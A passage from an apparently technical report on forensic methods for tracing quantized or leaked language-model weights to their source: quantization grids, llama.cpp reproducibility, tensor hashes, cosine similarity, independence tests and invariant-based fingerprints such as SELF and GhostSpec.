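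If the changes are random with a typical size of *s* steps, the strength of the repeating pattern is multiplied by exp(−2π²*s*²). At a twentieth of a step, 95% remains, and the weights still cluster visibly around the grid values. At half a step, less than 1% remains. The test would probably fail well before that point, because the analyst also has to estimate a separate grid for each block from the altered weights. However, many people fine-tune only some of the tensors, and the others keep their grids.

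Averaging two models usually destroys the grid as well. If only one parent came from a 4-bit file, each merged weight mixes a grid value with an arbitrary one. An analyst who has the other parent and knows the proportions can subtract its share, and the grid should reappear. Merges that stack layers don't change the weights, so a stacked model with grids in only some layers probably had one parent rebuilt from a quantized file.

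Whether evidence of the first quantization survives a second depends on their order. It survives a move from few bits to many, because a Q8_0 file made from a Q4_K one uses at most 16 of the 255 possible codes in each block, spaced about 15 apart. Going from many bits to few hides the evidence, because one Q4_K step covers about 15 steps of the earlier Q8_0 grid. The added error is also too small to measure easily. Independent errors add as squares, so an earlier Q8_0 stage raises the typical error of a Q4_K file by less than 1%, and an earlier Q5_K stage raises it from about 0.08 to 0.09.

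When llama.cpp requantizes a file, it copies any tensor that already has the type the new recipe calls for. A Q4_K_S file made from a Q4_K_M file therefore keeps the Q4_K tensors byte for byte, but most of the tensors that were in Q6_K are rounded a second time.

Someone can hide an earlier quantization by adding a random amount of up to half a step to every weight. This erases the grid completely and raises the typical error of a rebuilt Q4_K file only from about 0.08 to 0.11. A clear grid is therefore strong evidence of quantization, but its absence doesn't prove that a file is original.

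### Conversions that rearrange or rescale weights

Some conversions move or rescale the weights without changing the model's answers. If an analyst overlooks one, two copies of the same model can appear unrelated.

The most common case affects the query and key tensors of Llama-type models. These models represent each token's position by rotating pairs of numbers in the vectors that these tensors produce. Meta's code and llama.cpp pair neighbouring numbers, while Hugging Face's Transformers library pairs each number in the first half of a vector with one in the second half, so the two methods need the tensors' rows in different orders. *Why llama weight in huggingface need to do permute on wq/wk*, a question on Hugging Face's forum, quotes the line of code that reorders Meta's rows for Transformers. llama.cpp's conversion script reverses the change.

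In Llama-3.1-8B, the query and key tensors have 128 rows for each attention head, one of the parallel units that compare queries with keys. Row 64 of a head in the safetensors file becomes row 1 in the GGUF file, row 1 becomes row 2, and only the first and last rows stay in place. A direct comparison of the two files would show almost no similarity in the query and key tensors and a close match everywhere else, which is a reliable sign of reordering. The new order is fixed and public, so an analyst can reverse the change exactly. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool does this before comparing GGUF and safetensors files, and a Q4_K_M copy of Mistral 7B then scored 0.998 against its original. Reordering also doesn't change the quantization grid, because it moves whole rows and each block lies within a row.

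Mistakes in the row order can help to trace a file. 152334H, who rebuilt the leaked Miqu model at 16 bits from a 5-bit file, said an earlier rebuild's tensors were more wrongly arranged. llama.cpp's conversion script once made a similar mistake with models in NVFP4, a 4-bit format from Nvidia, by copying these weights directly without reordering the rows. According to llama.cpp's *convert : apply Q/K RoPE permutation in NVFP4 repack path*, the resulting models produced gibberish. A Llama-type NVFP4 file whose rows were not reordered therefore probably came from a version of the script before change 22611.

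Channel scaling protects important weights from rounding. AWQ, a widely used quantization method, multiplies selected columns of a tensor by a constant before rounding and divides the numbers that enter those columns by the same constant, so the two changes cancel out. Where possible, the program builds the division into the preceding tensor, often a norm tensor. For example, if it doubles a column, it halves the matching norm value from 1.5 to 0.75. An analyst with the original model will see that each column differs from its counterpart by a constant factor. Converters rarely quantize norm values, so the analyst can use them to find the factor almost exactly and divide it out, though rounding errors remain. Without a reference model, the analyst cannot tell which factors the program applied.

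Rotation is harder to reverse. QuaRot and SpinQuant spread unusually large values across many positions before quantization, so that no single weight widens the range of its block. They multiply the model's internal vectors by a rotation matrix, which changes a vector's direction but not its length. They build the rotation into each tensor that produces these vectors and the opposite rotation into each tensor that takes them as input. QuaRot uses a random rotation of a standard form, and SpinQuant learns one by training. Every rotated weight is a mixture of thousands of original weights, so comparing weights one by one shows nothing.

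One visible sign of rotation is that the norm values are all exactly 1, because the program has to move the original values into neighbouring tensors before it can rotate anything. If the analyst has the original model, they can use the token embeddings to undo the rotation. The embedding tensor has one row per token, so in Llama-3.1-8B it has 128,256 rows of 4,096 numbers. A standard least-squares method can find the rotation that best turns the original model's embeddings into the leaked model's, and the analyst can then apply it in reverse to the remaining leaked tensors.

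The analyst cannot recover the rotation without a candidate original. Rotation does not change a tensor's singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches vectors in different directions, so Bin Adil and Aamir store the largest ones. Moving norm values into the neighbouring tensors changes these values, so the analyst must do this to the reference model before comparing singular values.

| Conversion | What the analyst sees | Can the analyst undo it? |
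|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 to F16 | Every weight ends in three zero bits | Yes, almost always exactly |
| Reordering of query and key rows | Only the query and key tensors fail to match | Yes, exactly |
| Channel scaling | Columns differ by constant factors | Yes, with the original to compare, apart from rounding |
| Rotation | Norm values are all 1 and no weights match | Approximately, with the original to compare |
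| Quantization | Weights lie on a grid | No |

### Models that developers release at low precision

Some grids come from the developer, because the original release was already in low precision. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025 with the expert weights, which make up most of each model, in a 4-bit format called MXFP4. Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 with expert weights as 4-bit whole numbers. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 with most of the weights as 8-bit floating-point numbers.

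A converter can sometimes copy such weights without any loss. MXFP4 stores weights in blocks of 32 that share a power-of-two scale, and each weight is that scale times 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, either positive or negative. These values fit exactly into bfloat16, so the expert weights of gpt-oss can be expanded to 16 bits and compressed again without changing. llama.cpp has a preset that stores experts in MXFP4 and the other large tensors in Q8_0, and with gpt-oss only those other tensors need rounding. If a converter chooses Q4_K for the experts, the program must fit unevenly spaced values to an even grid and loses some precision.

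The 4-bit weights of Kimi K2 Thinking are stored in groups of 32 that share one scale, much like Q4_0. A program that copies the codes directly can keep them all, although the scales may need slight rounding. A program that expands the weights and searches for new scales may choose different ones and introduce errors. DeepSeek's format uses one scale for each 128-by-128 block of weights. Expanding R1 to bfloat16 slightly rounds most weights. DeepSeek-V3.1, released in August 2025, uses powers of two as scales, so its weights expand exactly.

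The type of grid helps to distinguish the developer's own compression from a later conversion. The spacing of MXFP4 or the large square blocks of DeepSeek's format may reflect how the developer released the model. The superblocks of Q4_K are specific to llama.cpp and related programs, and usually mean that the weights have been through a GGUF file. Developers who train for low precision generally keep more precise weights while training continues, so a copy of such a model without the expected grid might come from an internal checkpoint that the developer never published. It might also be a published copy that somebody has since fine-tuned. Comparing it with the released weights can show which explanation is right.

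## Exact matching: hashes and repeating the conversion

A cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 is, for practical purposes, unique to one sequence of bytes. Changing a single bit of a file changes about half the bits of its hash, in no predictable pattern. A 4-bit copy of a model has different bytes from the 16-bit original, so a developer can't use the original's hash to recognize the copy.

An analyst can still get an exact match by finding a published file identical to the suspect one, or by quantizing a candidate original in the same way and comparing the result with the suspect file.

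### Looking for a published copy

According to a forum answer in *Model File Lookup by SHA256 Hash*, Hugging Face had no public way to search for a model by its hash, so others built their own indexes. *GGUF Index*, a tool from Mozilla.ai, links the SHA-256 hashes of GGUF files to their addresses on the site. It covers past versions of each repository and lists every address where it has found the same file. SHA-Index, a community register, reads the hashes from the small pointer files that stand in for large files on Hugging Face, so it does not need to download weights. It treats the earliest upload as the original source, which can be wrong for leaks because a leaker may upload a model before its developer does.

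Both indexes use hashes of whole files, including the header. Correcting a spelling mistake in the model's name there makes the lookup fail, even though the weights are the same. llama.cpp's *llama-gguf-hash* avoids this by hashing only the tensor data, both as a whole and one tensor at a time. An analyst who suspects that a leaked file matches a particular published one can run the program on both and see which tensors differ, if any.

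### What a repeat conversion requires

If no published copy turns up, the analyst needs a candidate original and the settings of the conversion. Liu and Tsai divide the inputs into five groups:

- the full-precision weights
- the per-tensor recipe, meaning the quantization type of each tensor
- the importance matrix, if the converter used one
- the tokenizer, chat template and other metadata, which affect only the header
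- the build environment, which includes the llama.cpp release, the compiler, the type of processor and the compiler's floating-point settings

To find out how often outsiders can obtain all this, they took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. Two had no GGUF weights, which left the 198 mentioned earlier.

No header or model card gave the full build environment. Of the 19 cards that named the llama.cpp release, 18 followed the standard templates of two publishers. Sixty cards mentioned a platform such as Apple Silicon, but only for running the model, not for quantizing it. The weights and importance matrices were much easier to find. Both were available for up to 148 repositories, or 111 if the repository itself must contain a full-precision GGUF file.

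Liu and Tsai therefore conclude that an outsider can verify none of the 198 files from recorded information alone. Some can still be reproduced by guessing the environment, as Liu and Tsai did for three files in their own trial.

### The trial

The trial used four repositories from the Hugging Face account bartowski, which documents its conversions better than most. Each contained a full-precision GGUF file, the importance matrix and quantized versions in Q4_K_M and Q8_0, and each model card listed the llama.cpp release used. Liu and Tsai repeated the eight conversions on an x86 processor, the usual type in PCs, and on an Apple M4, which is an arm64 processor. They then compared the SHA-256 hash of every tensor with that of the same tensor in the published file.

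They began with only the information on the card and the standard preset for each format. They then added the recipe, which they read from the published file, and finally changed a compiler setting called floating-point contraction. The table gives the number of tensors that matched exactly.

| File | Total tensors | x86, card only | x86, with recipe | arm64, with recipe | arm64, with recipe and contraction off |
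|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B Q4_K_M | 335 | 260 | 335 | 193 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-2B Q4_K_M | 335 | 260 | 335 | 193 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-4B Q4_K_M | 441 | 341 | 441 | 252 | 441 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Q4_K_M | 339 | 170 | 170 | 141 | 141 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B Q8_0 | 335 | 299 | 335 | 334 | 334 |
| Qwen3.5-2B Q8_0 | 335 | 299 | 335 | 334 | 334 |
| Qwen3.5-4B Q8_0 | 441 | 393 | 441 | 441 | 441 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Q8_0 | 339 | 339 | 339 | 339 | 339 |

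The card's information alone was not enough to reproduce any of the Q4_K_M files. After both missing inputs were added, seven of the eight files matched completely on x86 and five on arm64. In two of the arm64 failures, only one tensor differed, and some of its blocks contained only zeros. x86 and arm64 processors write different codes for such a block, but the restored weights are identical.

The cards gave only the format name, which didn't identify the recipe because bartowski had departed from the preset for the Qwen3.5 models. Liu and Tsai also tested all 23 quantized versions of the 0.8B model. They reproduced none from the format name alone and all 23 with the recipe. An analyst with a GGUF file doesn't have this problem, because the file's tensor table contains the recipe and llama.cpp's quantizer accepts a list of types for individual tensors.

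The file that never matched was the Q4_K_M version of Qwen2.5-7B. bartowski made it with an older llama.cpp release that adapts its quantizing code to the instructions the local processor supports. Liu and Tsai tried six combinations of processor, compiler and contraction setting, and the best one reproduced 170 of the 339 tensors. Even that number overstates the agreement, because llama.cpp does not quantize 141 of the model's tensors (five norm and bias tensors in each of the 28 layers, plus a final norm). In the worst combinations, these would account for every match.

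### The importance matrix has to be the same file

All these conversions used bartowski's published importance matrix. Liu and Tsai also tried to recompute the matrix for the 0.8B model, using the same llama.cpp release and an identical copy of the sample text. The new matrix had the right 186 entries and token counts, but none of its importance values matched exactly. Although the values typically differed by only about 0.006%, quantizing with the new matrix changed 141 of the 335 tensors.

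An analyst therefore needs the converter's own matrix file, and knowing which text went into it is not enough. If a suspect file matches only when the analyst uses a matrix found on one person's computer, that person probably converted the model or supplied the matrix to whoever did. If the matrix is publicly available, the match is much weaker evidence, because anyone could have downloaded it.

Some tensors can still match even if the analyst doesn't have the matrix. In the Northmoor example, the header lists 224 matrix entries, but a Q4_K_M file of that model has 226 quantized tensors. The other two are the token embeddings and the output tensor, which llama.cpp quantizes without a matrix. If Northmoor supplied its original, the analyst might be able to reproduce those two exactly, along with the 66 unquantized tensors. But fine-tuning often leaves these tensors unchanged, so the analyst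 should check whether Meta's model produces the same matches.

### Why honest conversions differ

Quantization involves no randomness. Liu and Tsai ran each of 16 setups ten times, and each setup produced the same file every time. The differences between machines come from how they round intermediate results.

Many steps in quantization multiply two numbers and add a third. A processor can round after each operation, or it can fuse the two and round only at the end. For example, a processor that keeps three significant digits might calculate 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. The exact product is 5.6088. If the processor rounds this to 5.61 before subtracting, the result is 0.01. The fused operation gives 0.0088. Real processors keep more digits, so the results of the two methods differ by much less.

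In floating-point contraction, a compiler replaces separate operations with fused ones, and the programmer may not know it has done so. *-ffp-contract=fast* (2021) explains that a different optimization level or an unrelated change elsewhere in the code can alter the result. The problem also occurs outside language models. 3GPP, a telecommunications standards body, reports in *Compiler floating-point operation optimizations causing non-BE behaviour* that one of its software projects lost bit-exact output after the clang compiler began to use contraction by default.

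In llama.cpp, contraction affects the search for each block's scale. When two scales are almost equally good, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the search picks, and a different scale can change the codes of the block's weights. Recent releases use fused operations in this search on arm64 but not in a standard x86 build, so the two builds produce different files. Ordinary Q8_0 quantization has no such search and therefore usually gives the same result everywhere.

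Liu and Tsai measured the effect on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct by quantizing it with contraction on and off, without an importance matrix. In the Q4_K_M files, 0.22% of the weights differed, with a median change of 0.014 standard deviations, about a twentieth of a quantization step. In the Q5_K_M files, 0.056% differed. The share of differing bytes in Q4_K_M files grew with model size across versions with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion weights, so the share of differing weights may exceed 0.22% in larger models.

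### Full matches, near matches and mismatches

A full match of the quantized tensors is nearly conclusive evidence of which weights they came from. By a rough calculation from the step size, fewer than one in ten 4-bit codes would match between two unrelated models, and a model has billions of codes. The source could still be a near-identical model, since rounding can hide a very small change to a few weights. A match also doesn't identify who did the conversion, because anyone with the same inputs gets the same result.

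A near match is still strong evidence if the analyst counts differing weights rather than differing tensors. A single changed byte changes a tensor's hash, so a difference in 0.22% of the weights can make almost every quantized tensor fail to match. Liu and Tsai tried four times to reproduce the published Q4_K_M file of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and got three different versions, none of which matched the published file. But when they compared one of these rebuilds with the published file, only 0.13% of the weights differed by more than a tenth of a standard deviation.

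Further training would normally leave a much larger difference. By a similar rough calculation, even a fine-tune with a cosine similarity of 0.9999 to its parent would change about 4% of the 4-bit codes. The location of the differences can also help tell the two causes apart, because contraction affects searched tensors throughout the model, whereas a fine-tune may alter some tensors heavily and leave others identical.

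A near match cannot prove that nobody altered the copy. Liu and Tsai estimated that about 2 million small, randomly placed edits to the 1.5B model could pass as ordinary differences between machines. They also deliberately edited the embedding of a single token, keeping each change too small to stand out, and the model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". If a developer gave two customers copies that differ in only a few weights, a near match might identify the model but not the customer.

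A mismatch does not rule out the candidate original if the analyst doesn't know the conversion settings. The 7B file in the trial did not match in any configuration, even though its publisher, source weights, importance matrix and llama.cpp release were all known. With an anonymous leak, the analyst often has to guess most of these. A mismatch is informative only if the same setup has reproduced other files from the same converter, or if the format hardly depends on the setup. For example, a Q8_0 file that differs from the candidate original in most of its tensors probably came from different weights.

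### The recipe as a trace of the converter

bartowski is not the only converter with distinctive recipes. Unsloth, a company that publishes many quantized models, adjusts the type of every possible layer, and the combination varies from model to model. Other publishers make different choices for the same model. *Quantization Insights*, a personal benchmark site, compared two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 mixture-of-experts models at about 4 bits. The publisher AesSedai kept the attention tensors and shared experts at Q8_0, while Unsloth used its own method to choose which layers to store more precisely.

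Recipes can also help date a file. Unsloth introduced version 3.1 of its method in November 2026 for three models, including Qwen3.8-27B. If a leaked fine-tune of that model has a recipe that first appeared in Unsloth's version 3.1 files, somebody most likely quantized the fine-tune after those files came out.

However, *GGUF Clone*, a free program, can read the recipe from any published GGUF file and apply it to another model of the same architecture. It also uses the importance matrix from that file's repository and can copy metadata such as the chat template. The publisher of *Qwen3.8 27B Unleashed GGUF*, a version of Alibaba's model with its refusals removed, states that the per-tensor recipe came from Unsloth's file. An analyst who relied on the recipe alone would wrongly attribute that conversion to Unsloth.

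A matching recipe narrows the search most when it is unusual and the converter has never published it, and very little when thousands of people have downloaded it.

### Making conversions repeatable

In July 2026, a contributor to llama.cpp proposed fixing the contraction problem with change 25353, which would turn contraction off for the quantizing code, whatever the compiler's default. In Liu and Tsai's tests, turning it off made x86 and arm64 produce identical output in each of the four formats they tried. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 10.750 without contraction and 10.744 with it, a difference within the margin of error. The proposal was still open in September 2026, so llama.cpp did not yet turn contraction off by default.

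The same contributor wrote ggufpacker, which stores the inputs of a conversion together so that others can repeat it. For files made with the fix, the project publishes signed-off results showing that different machines produced the same bytes. According to Liu and Tsai, ggufpacker can also reproduce older Q8_0 files exactly, but most older k-quants need an extra file of corrections, and the project cannot certify them as repeatable.

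These tools will mainly help with files from honest publishers, because a leaker has no reason to record the settings. A fix adopted now also would not change the files already in circulation. But if hobbyists used the fix by default, analysts would have one fewer setting to guess.

### The need for the original

All of this requires the original weights. Anyone can download the weights of an openly released model and repeat the conversion, but only the developer of a secret model can do so, unless it shares the weights with an investigator. Outsiders who have only the parent model can show that the suspect file is not a plain conversion of the parent, but they cannot reproduce the file.

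A developer could let others check for a match without giving them the weights. Since Q8_0 output hardly depends on the machine, the developer could quantize its model to Q8_0 and give an inspector the hash of each tensor. The inspector could compare these with the tensor hashes of a leaked Q8_0 file, though not with those of a file in another format. The developer's hashes would have to date from before the leak, because anyone who has the leaked file can calculate its hashes and present them as proof of ownership.

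## Comparing degraded weights with known models

A single wrong setting can stop an analyst from reproducing a file exactly. Measuring how similar two sets of weights are is less sensitive to such errors, and the reference model can be an ancestor instead of the exact original. Rounding lowers most similarity scores slightly, but they remain useful as long as related models still score clearly higher than unrelated ones. Some methods separate the two groups much better than others.

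### Cosine similarity and rounding

The simplest method treats each tensor as a list of numbers and calculates the cosine similarity between corresponding lists from the two models. It multiplies each weight in one list by its counterpart in the other, adds up the products and divides the total by the norm of each list, which is the square root of the sum of its squared weights.

cos(w, v) = Σ wᵢvᵢ / (|w| |v|)

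The effect of rounding follows from this formula. Let w be the original weights and v = w + n the copy, where the rounding error n has length e|w|. If the error is independent of the weights, the products of the two largely cancel out and the top of the fraction is about |w|². Independent quantities add as squares, so the length of v is about |w|√(1 + e²). Dividing gives:

cos(w, v) ≈ 1/√(1 + e²)

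For Q4_K, e is about 0.08 and the formula predicts a score of 0.997. This fits the 0.998 that Bin Adil and Aamir measured for the Q4_K_M copy of Mistral 7B. A slightly higher score makes sense because the Q4_K_M preset keeps some tensors in Q6_K.

| Type | Typical error (e) | Predicted similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 0.005 | 0.99999 |
| Q6_K | 0.02 | 0.9998 |
| Q5_K | 0.04 | 0.999 |
| Q4_K | 0.08 | 0.997 |
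| Q3_K | 0.15 | 0.99 |
| 2-bit | 0.34 | 0.95 |

The 2-bit error is an estimate for normally distributed weights, quantized in blocks of 16 with four possible codes per weight. The scores for 3 and 2 bits are predicted, not measured, and the assumption of independent error is less accurate when the quantization steps are this large. An analyst with a 2-bit file can check the figure by quantizing a known model in the same way.

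Even a score of 0.95 is far above chance. Bin Adil and Aamir's 4-bit Mistral copy scored only 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. For two unrelated lists of half a million numbers, the expected size of the score is one divided by the square root of the list's length, or about 0.0014. Rounding alone therefore cannot make a copy look unrelated to its original.

A high cosine similarity between two models' norm tensors means little unless the analyst knows what unrelated models score on them. Rounding rarely affects these tensors, but their values are mostly positive, and even unrelated lists of positive numbers point in similar directions. Two independent lists with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3 would have a cosine similarity of about 0.92.

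### Quantized copies of fine-tuned models

Most leaked models will differ from any public reference by more than rounding, because the developer trained them further. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared Llama 2 7B with six models produced by training it further. The similarity was 0.999 for Vicuna, after 370 million tokens, and 0.93 for a Chinese version, after 13 billion. It fell to 0.53 for CodeLlama, after 500 billion tokens, and to 0.51 for Llemma, a mathematics model, after 700 billion.

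Quantizing such a model reduces its similarity to the parent by the same factor as before, because the rounding error is independent of the parent's weights too. A 4-bit copy of Llemma should still score 0.51 (0.51 × 0.997), and a 2-bit copy about 0.48. Both scores are more than a hundred times that of the unrelated model in Bin Adil and Aamir's test.

If the Northmoor model had a similarity of 0.995 to Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after fine-tuning, the hobbyist's 4-bit copy would score about 0.992. That would be almost conclusive evidence that the two models share an origin. But an investigator could not tell from the score alone how much of the difference came from training. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool may label a plain 4-bit copy of a base model a fine-tune, with a note that it could equally be a quantized copy.

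Low scores need more careful interpretation because published results disagree. *SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) reprints direct similarities to Llama 2 from an earlier paper, giving 0.01 for Llemma and 0.025 for WizardMath, a fine-tune that scored 0.9996 in Tang and colleagues' test. *Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.51 for Llemma, which supports the higher figures. Misalignment may be the cause of the low scores. If a program joins all the tensors into one list, a few extra tokens in one model's vocabulary shift the position of every value after them. An analyst should therefore compare the models tensor by tensor before concluding that they are unrelated.

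### How modelDNA reads a compressed file

Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, modelDNA, compares samples of the weights instead of whole models. Sampling a model with 7 billion weights takes around two minutes on an ordinary connection, because the tool reads 100 to 300 MB instead of about 15 GB. It takes 32 runs of 16,384 weights from each large tensor and calculates their positions from a fixed seed, the tensor's function, its layer and its size. The tool therefore samples two models with the same dimensions in the same places, even if their tensors have different names.

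The tool can do this with a GGUF file because every quantization type packs a fixed number of weights into a fixed number of bytes. A Q4_K superblock, for example, holds 256 weights in 144 bytes. To read 16,384 weights starting at number 1,000,000, the tool downloads superblocks 3,906 to 3,970, which total 9,360 bytes. It then dequantizes them with llama.cpp's code, discards the extra weights at both ends and reverses the reordering of query and key rows. For the Mistral copy, it needed 149 MB of a 4.4 GB file.

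The resulting fingerprint has four parts: the sampled weights, the norm and bias values, the largest singular values of some tensors, and a curve of how the spread of the weights changes from layer to layer. The anonymous group in the Pangu dispute relied on such curves and reported a correlation of 0.927 between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B, compared with roughly 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated pairs of models. By the noise formula, 4-bit rounding changes the spread of a tensor's weights by only about 0.3%, so quantization should barely affect the curve. The curve separates related from unrelated models less sharply than the sampled weights do, but it can be used to compare models whose tensors have different shapes.

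GPTQ, a widely used quantization method, packs several 4-bit codes into each stored integer and keeps the scales in separate tensors. modelDNA does not unpack the codes, so it abstains from comparing these tensors. Bin Adil and Aamir call this an engineering gap rather than a limit of the method, and an analyst can still compare the weights as usual by first expanding the file to 16 bits. In their test of one GPTQ copy, the tool still ranked the true parent first using the remaining signals. When a signal is missing, modelDNA substitutes the average for unrelated models, so missing evidence cannot raise the probability of a match.

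A compressed fingerprint is about 1.5 MB, and a developer could deposit one with an inspector before any leak. Unlike the tensor hashes described earlier, the fingerprint should work with copies in any GGUF type.

### Testing whether two models had the same starting point

A cosine similarity of 0.51 is much higher than 0.003, but it does not give the probability that two independent models would match so well by chance. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, designed a test that does. It assumes that the developers trained the two models separately, starting from independent random weights, and calculates how unlikely the observed similarity would then be. Two models count as independent even if they were trained on the same data or one was trained on the other's outputs.

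The test uses the hidden units of a model's feed-forward layers, which process each token separately between the attention steps. Llama 2 7B has 11,008 hidden units in each layer. Each unit has its own row of weights in a tensor called the up projection. Anyone can reorder the units without changing the model's answers, provided they reorder the neighbouring tensors to match. Fine-tuning normally keeps the order, so unit 17 of a fine-tuned model still corresponds to unit 17 of its parent. Two models with separate random starting weights have no such correspondence.

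In the simplest version of the test, the analyst shuffles the reference model's units 99 times and compares each shuffled version with the suspect. If the two models are independent, the real order has no advantage over the shuffled ones and will score highest in exactly one case out of 100. The p-value, which is the probability of such a good result by chance, is then 0.01. Getting a much smaller value this way would take an impractical number of shuffles, so Zhu and colleagues use a faster procedure:

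1. Calculate the cosine similarity between every row of the reference model's up projection and every row of the suspect's.
2. Find the one-to-one pairing of rows that gives the highest total similarity.
3. Measure how closely the pairing follows the original order, using a rank correlation.
4. Convert the correlation into a p-value and combine the values from all layers.

With *h* units, the rank correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/(h(h² − 1)), where *d* is the difference in position between paired units. Suppose a layer has five units. If units 1, 2 and 3 pair with the units in the same positions and units 4 and 5 swap places, Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 0.9. If the five units instead pair with units 3, 5, 1, 2 and 4, in that order, Σd² is 22 and the correlation is −0.1. With thousands of units per layer, even a weak tendency to keep the original order is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

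The p-values are exact because neither the distribution of the random starting weights nor the training method depends on the order of the units. If the starting weights had put the units in another order, training would have produced the same reference model with its units in that order, so every order was equally likely. This assumption holds for standard training methods such as Adam, but would fail if, for example, a developer set each unit's learning rate by its position.

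These conditions apply only to the reference model. The proof holds however the suspect was trained or altered, and quantizing an independent model cannot make it depend on the reference. Quantization therefore cannot cause extra false alarms. It can weaken the test, but probably not by much. Each row in a model of this size has 4,096 weights, so unrelated rows typically score within about 0.016 of zero, while a row's true counterpart should score 0.997 at 4 bits and 0.95 at 2 bits.

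Zhu and colleagues ran the test on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the Llama 7B architecture. The 69 related pairs all had p-values below about 10⁻³⁰⁷, too small for the software to represent. One of these pairs was Llama 2 and Llemma, despite the amount of training that separates them. Llama 2's p-values against four independent models ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. They also trained two OLMo models on the same data with different random starting weights. At four points during training, the p-values were between 0.64 and 0.82, so training on the same data did not make the models look related. The test also linked Miqu to Llama 2 70B.

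A tiny p-value shows that two models have a common origin, but it doesn't show which came first. Two fine-tunes of Llama 2 are related although neither descends from the other. Cosine similarity has the same limitation, since comparing A with B gives the same score as comparing B with A. The analyst needs other evidence to establish the direction of descent, such as release dates or a quantization grid that appears in only one of the files.

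### A second test for rearranged models

If somebody shuffles a model's hidden units after fine-tuning it, the first test will probably miss the relationship. Zhu and colleagues designed a second test for this case. In Llama-type models, each unit also has a row in another tensor, the gate, and the model multiplies the outputs of the two rows. Anyone who moves a unit has to move both rows, or the model stops working properly.

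The analyst runs both models on the same text and pairs their units twice, first by the outputs of the gate and then by those of the up projection. The two pairings recover the same shuffle if the models are related and have nothing in common if they are unrelated. This second test needs more computing than the first because the analyst has to run both models.

The test's p-values are not mathematically exact, but on 141 independent pairs they were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be. All the related pairs scored close to zero. This held even when the researchers replaced feed-forward layers of Vicuna, one at a time, with layers twice as wide that they had trained from scratch. The test also identified the layers of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta had used to build the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. One pair of independent OLMo models scored 0.027, which would count as related at the usual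 5% threshold. Since related models score much lower than that, an analyst can set a far stricter threshold and miss few of them.

This test should also work on models rotated with QuaRot or SpinQuant, because the outputs of the gate and up projections stay the same after rotation, apart from rounding.

### Singular values and other invariants

Some methods avoid the problem of rearrangement by calculating quantities that it cannot change. The query and key tensors, for example, affect the model's answers only through their product. Somebody could multiply the query tensor by an invertible matrix C and the key tensor by the matching inverse. Both tensors would look completely different, but the product would stay the same:

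(W_Q C)(W_K C⁻ᵀ)ᵀ = W_Q C C⁻¹ W_Kᵀ = W_Q W_Kᵀ

HuRef, a method from 2024, uses products of this kind. It combines tensors from the last two layers with the embeddings of some rarely used tokens and compares the results by cosine similarity. The choice of tokens is a weakness. Zhang, Xu and Zheng searched for tokens that would make Qwen1.5-7B resemble the unrelated Llama 2 7B and raised the similarity from 28% to 95% without changing either model. Someone could do the same to accuse an innocent developer, so both sides in a dispute should agree on the tokens before comparing the models.

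Zhang, Xu and Zheng propose SELF, a method that needs no tokens. It takes the 256 largest singular values of the query-key product in each of the first eight layers, together with the largest eigenvalues of a related product. Rotating or reordering the model's internal vectors does not change these numbers. SELF then adds up the differences between two models' numbers to get a distance, and counts a distance below 24 as evidence of descent.

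If rounding adds an error E to a tensor, a theorem by Hermann Weyl shows that no singular value can change by more than the largest singular value of E. For a 4,096 × 4,096 tensor whose weights have a standard deviation of *s*, random 4-bit errors of 0.08*s* have a largest singular value of about 2 × 0.08*s* × √4,096, or 10*s*. The tensor's own largest singular value would be about 128*s* if its weights were random, and is usually larger after training. Rounding can therefore shift a singular value by at most about 8% of the largest one, and normally by much less. The limit for a product of two tensors is looser because both contribute errors.

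Eigenvalues can be more sensitive. Zhang, Xu and Zheng found that in the first eight layers of Llama 2 7B, a small error could move an eigenvalue by 21 to 35 times the size of the error on average, and in one case by more than 900 times. These figures are also worst cases, and the changes measured in fine-tuned models were far smaller.

The table gives SELF's distances for quantized copies and, for comparison, for other models.

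| Compared with the base model | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit copy | 0.0041 | 0.0156 |
| 4-bit copy | 0.0041 | 0.0156 |
| Official instruct or chat version | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Most distant fine-tune | 20.98 | 12.71 |
| Closest unrelated model | 44.93 | 34.53 |

The quantized copies' apparent near-perfect match is suspicious because the 4-bit and 8-bit copies have the same distance to four decimal places. Rounding errors are about 16 times as large at 4 bits as at 8 bits, so the distances should differ. The software may have loaded the same weights both times, possibly without any rounding. Weyl's theorem is a better reason than this table to expect SELF to work on quantized models.

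GhostSpec, the method in *Ghost in the Transformer*, uses the singular values of the query-key product and of a similar product of the value and output tensors. It can also compare models with different numbers of layers. It measures the distance between every layer of one model and every layer of the other, then finds the best pairing that keeps the layers in order, with a small penalty for each layer it skips.

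Wang and colleagues tested GhostSpec on a version of Llama 2 cut from 7 billion weights to 1.3 billion. It scored 0.89, above its threshold of 0.85, while direct comparison scored 0. The products are essential to this kind of robustness. When the researchers scaled and rearranged a model's tensors, GhostSpec still scored 0.98, but a version that used the singular values of individual tensors fell to 0.26. modelDNA stores the singular values of individual tensors, which survive rotation and reordering but not this sort of scaling.

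GhostSpec also found that Pangu Pro MoE was most similar to Qwen2.5-14B and one of its fine-tunes. This supports the anonymous group's claim with a different kind of measurement, although Wang and colleagues say confirming it would take further evidence. Their method has a second, simpler score with a threshold of 0.61. One unrelated pair reached 0.6097, so an analyst shouldn't rely on that score alone.

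### Comparing activations

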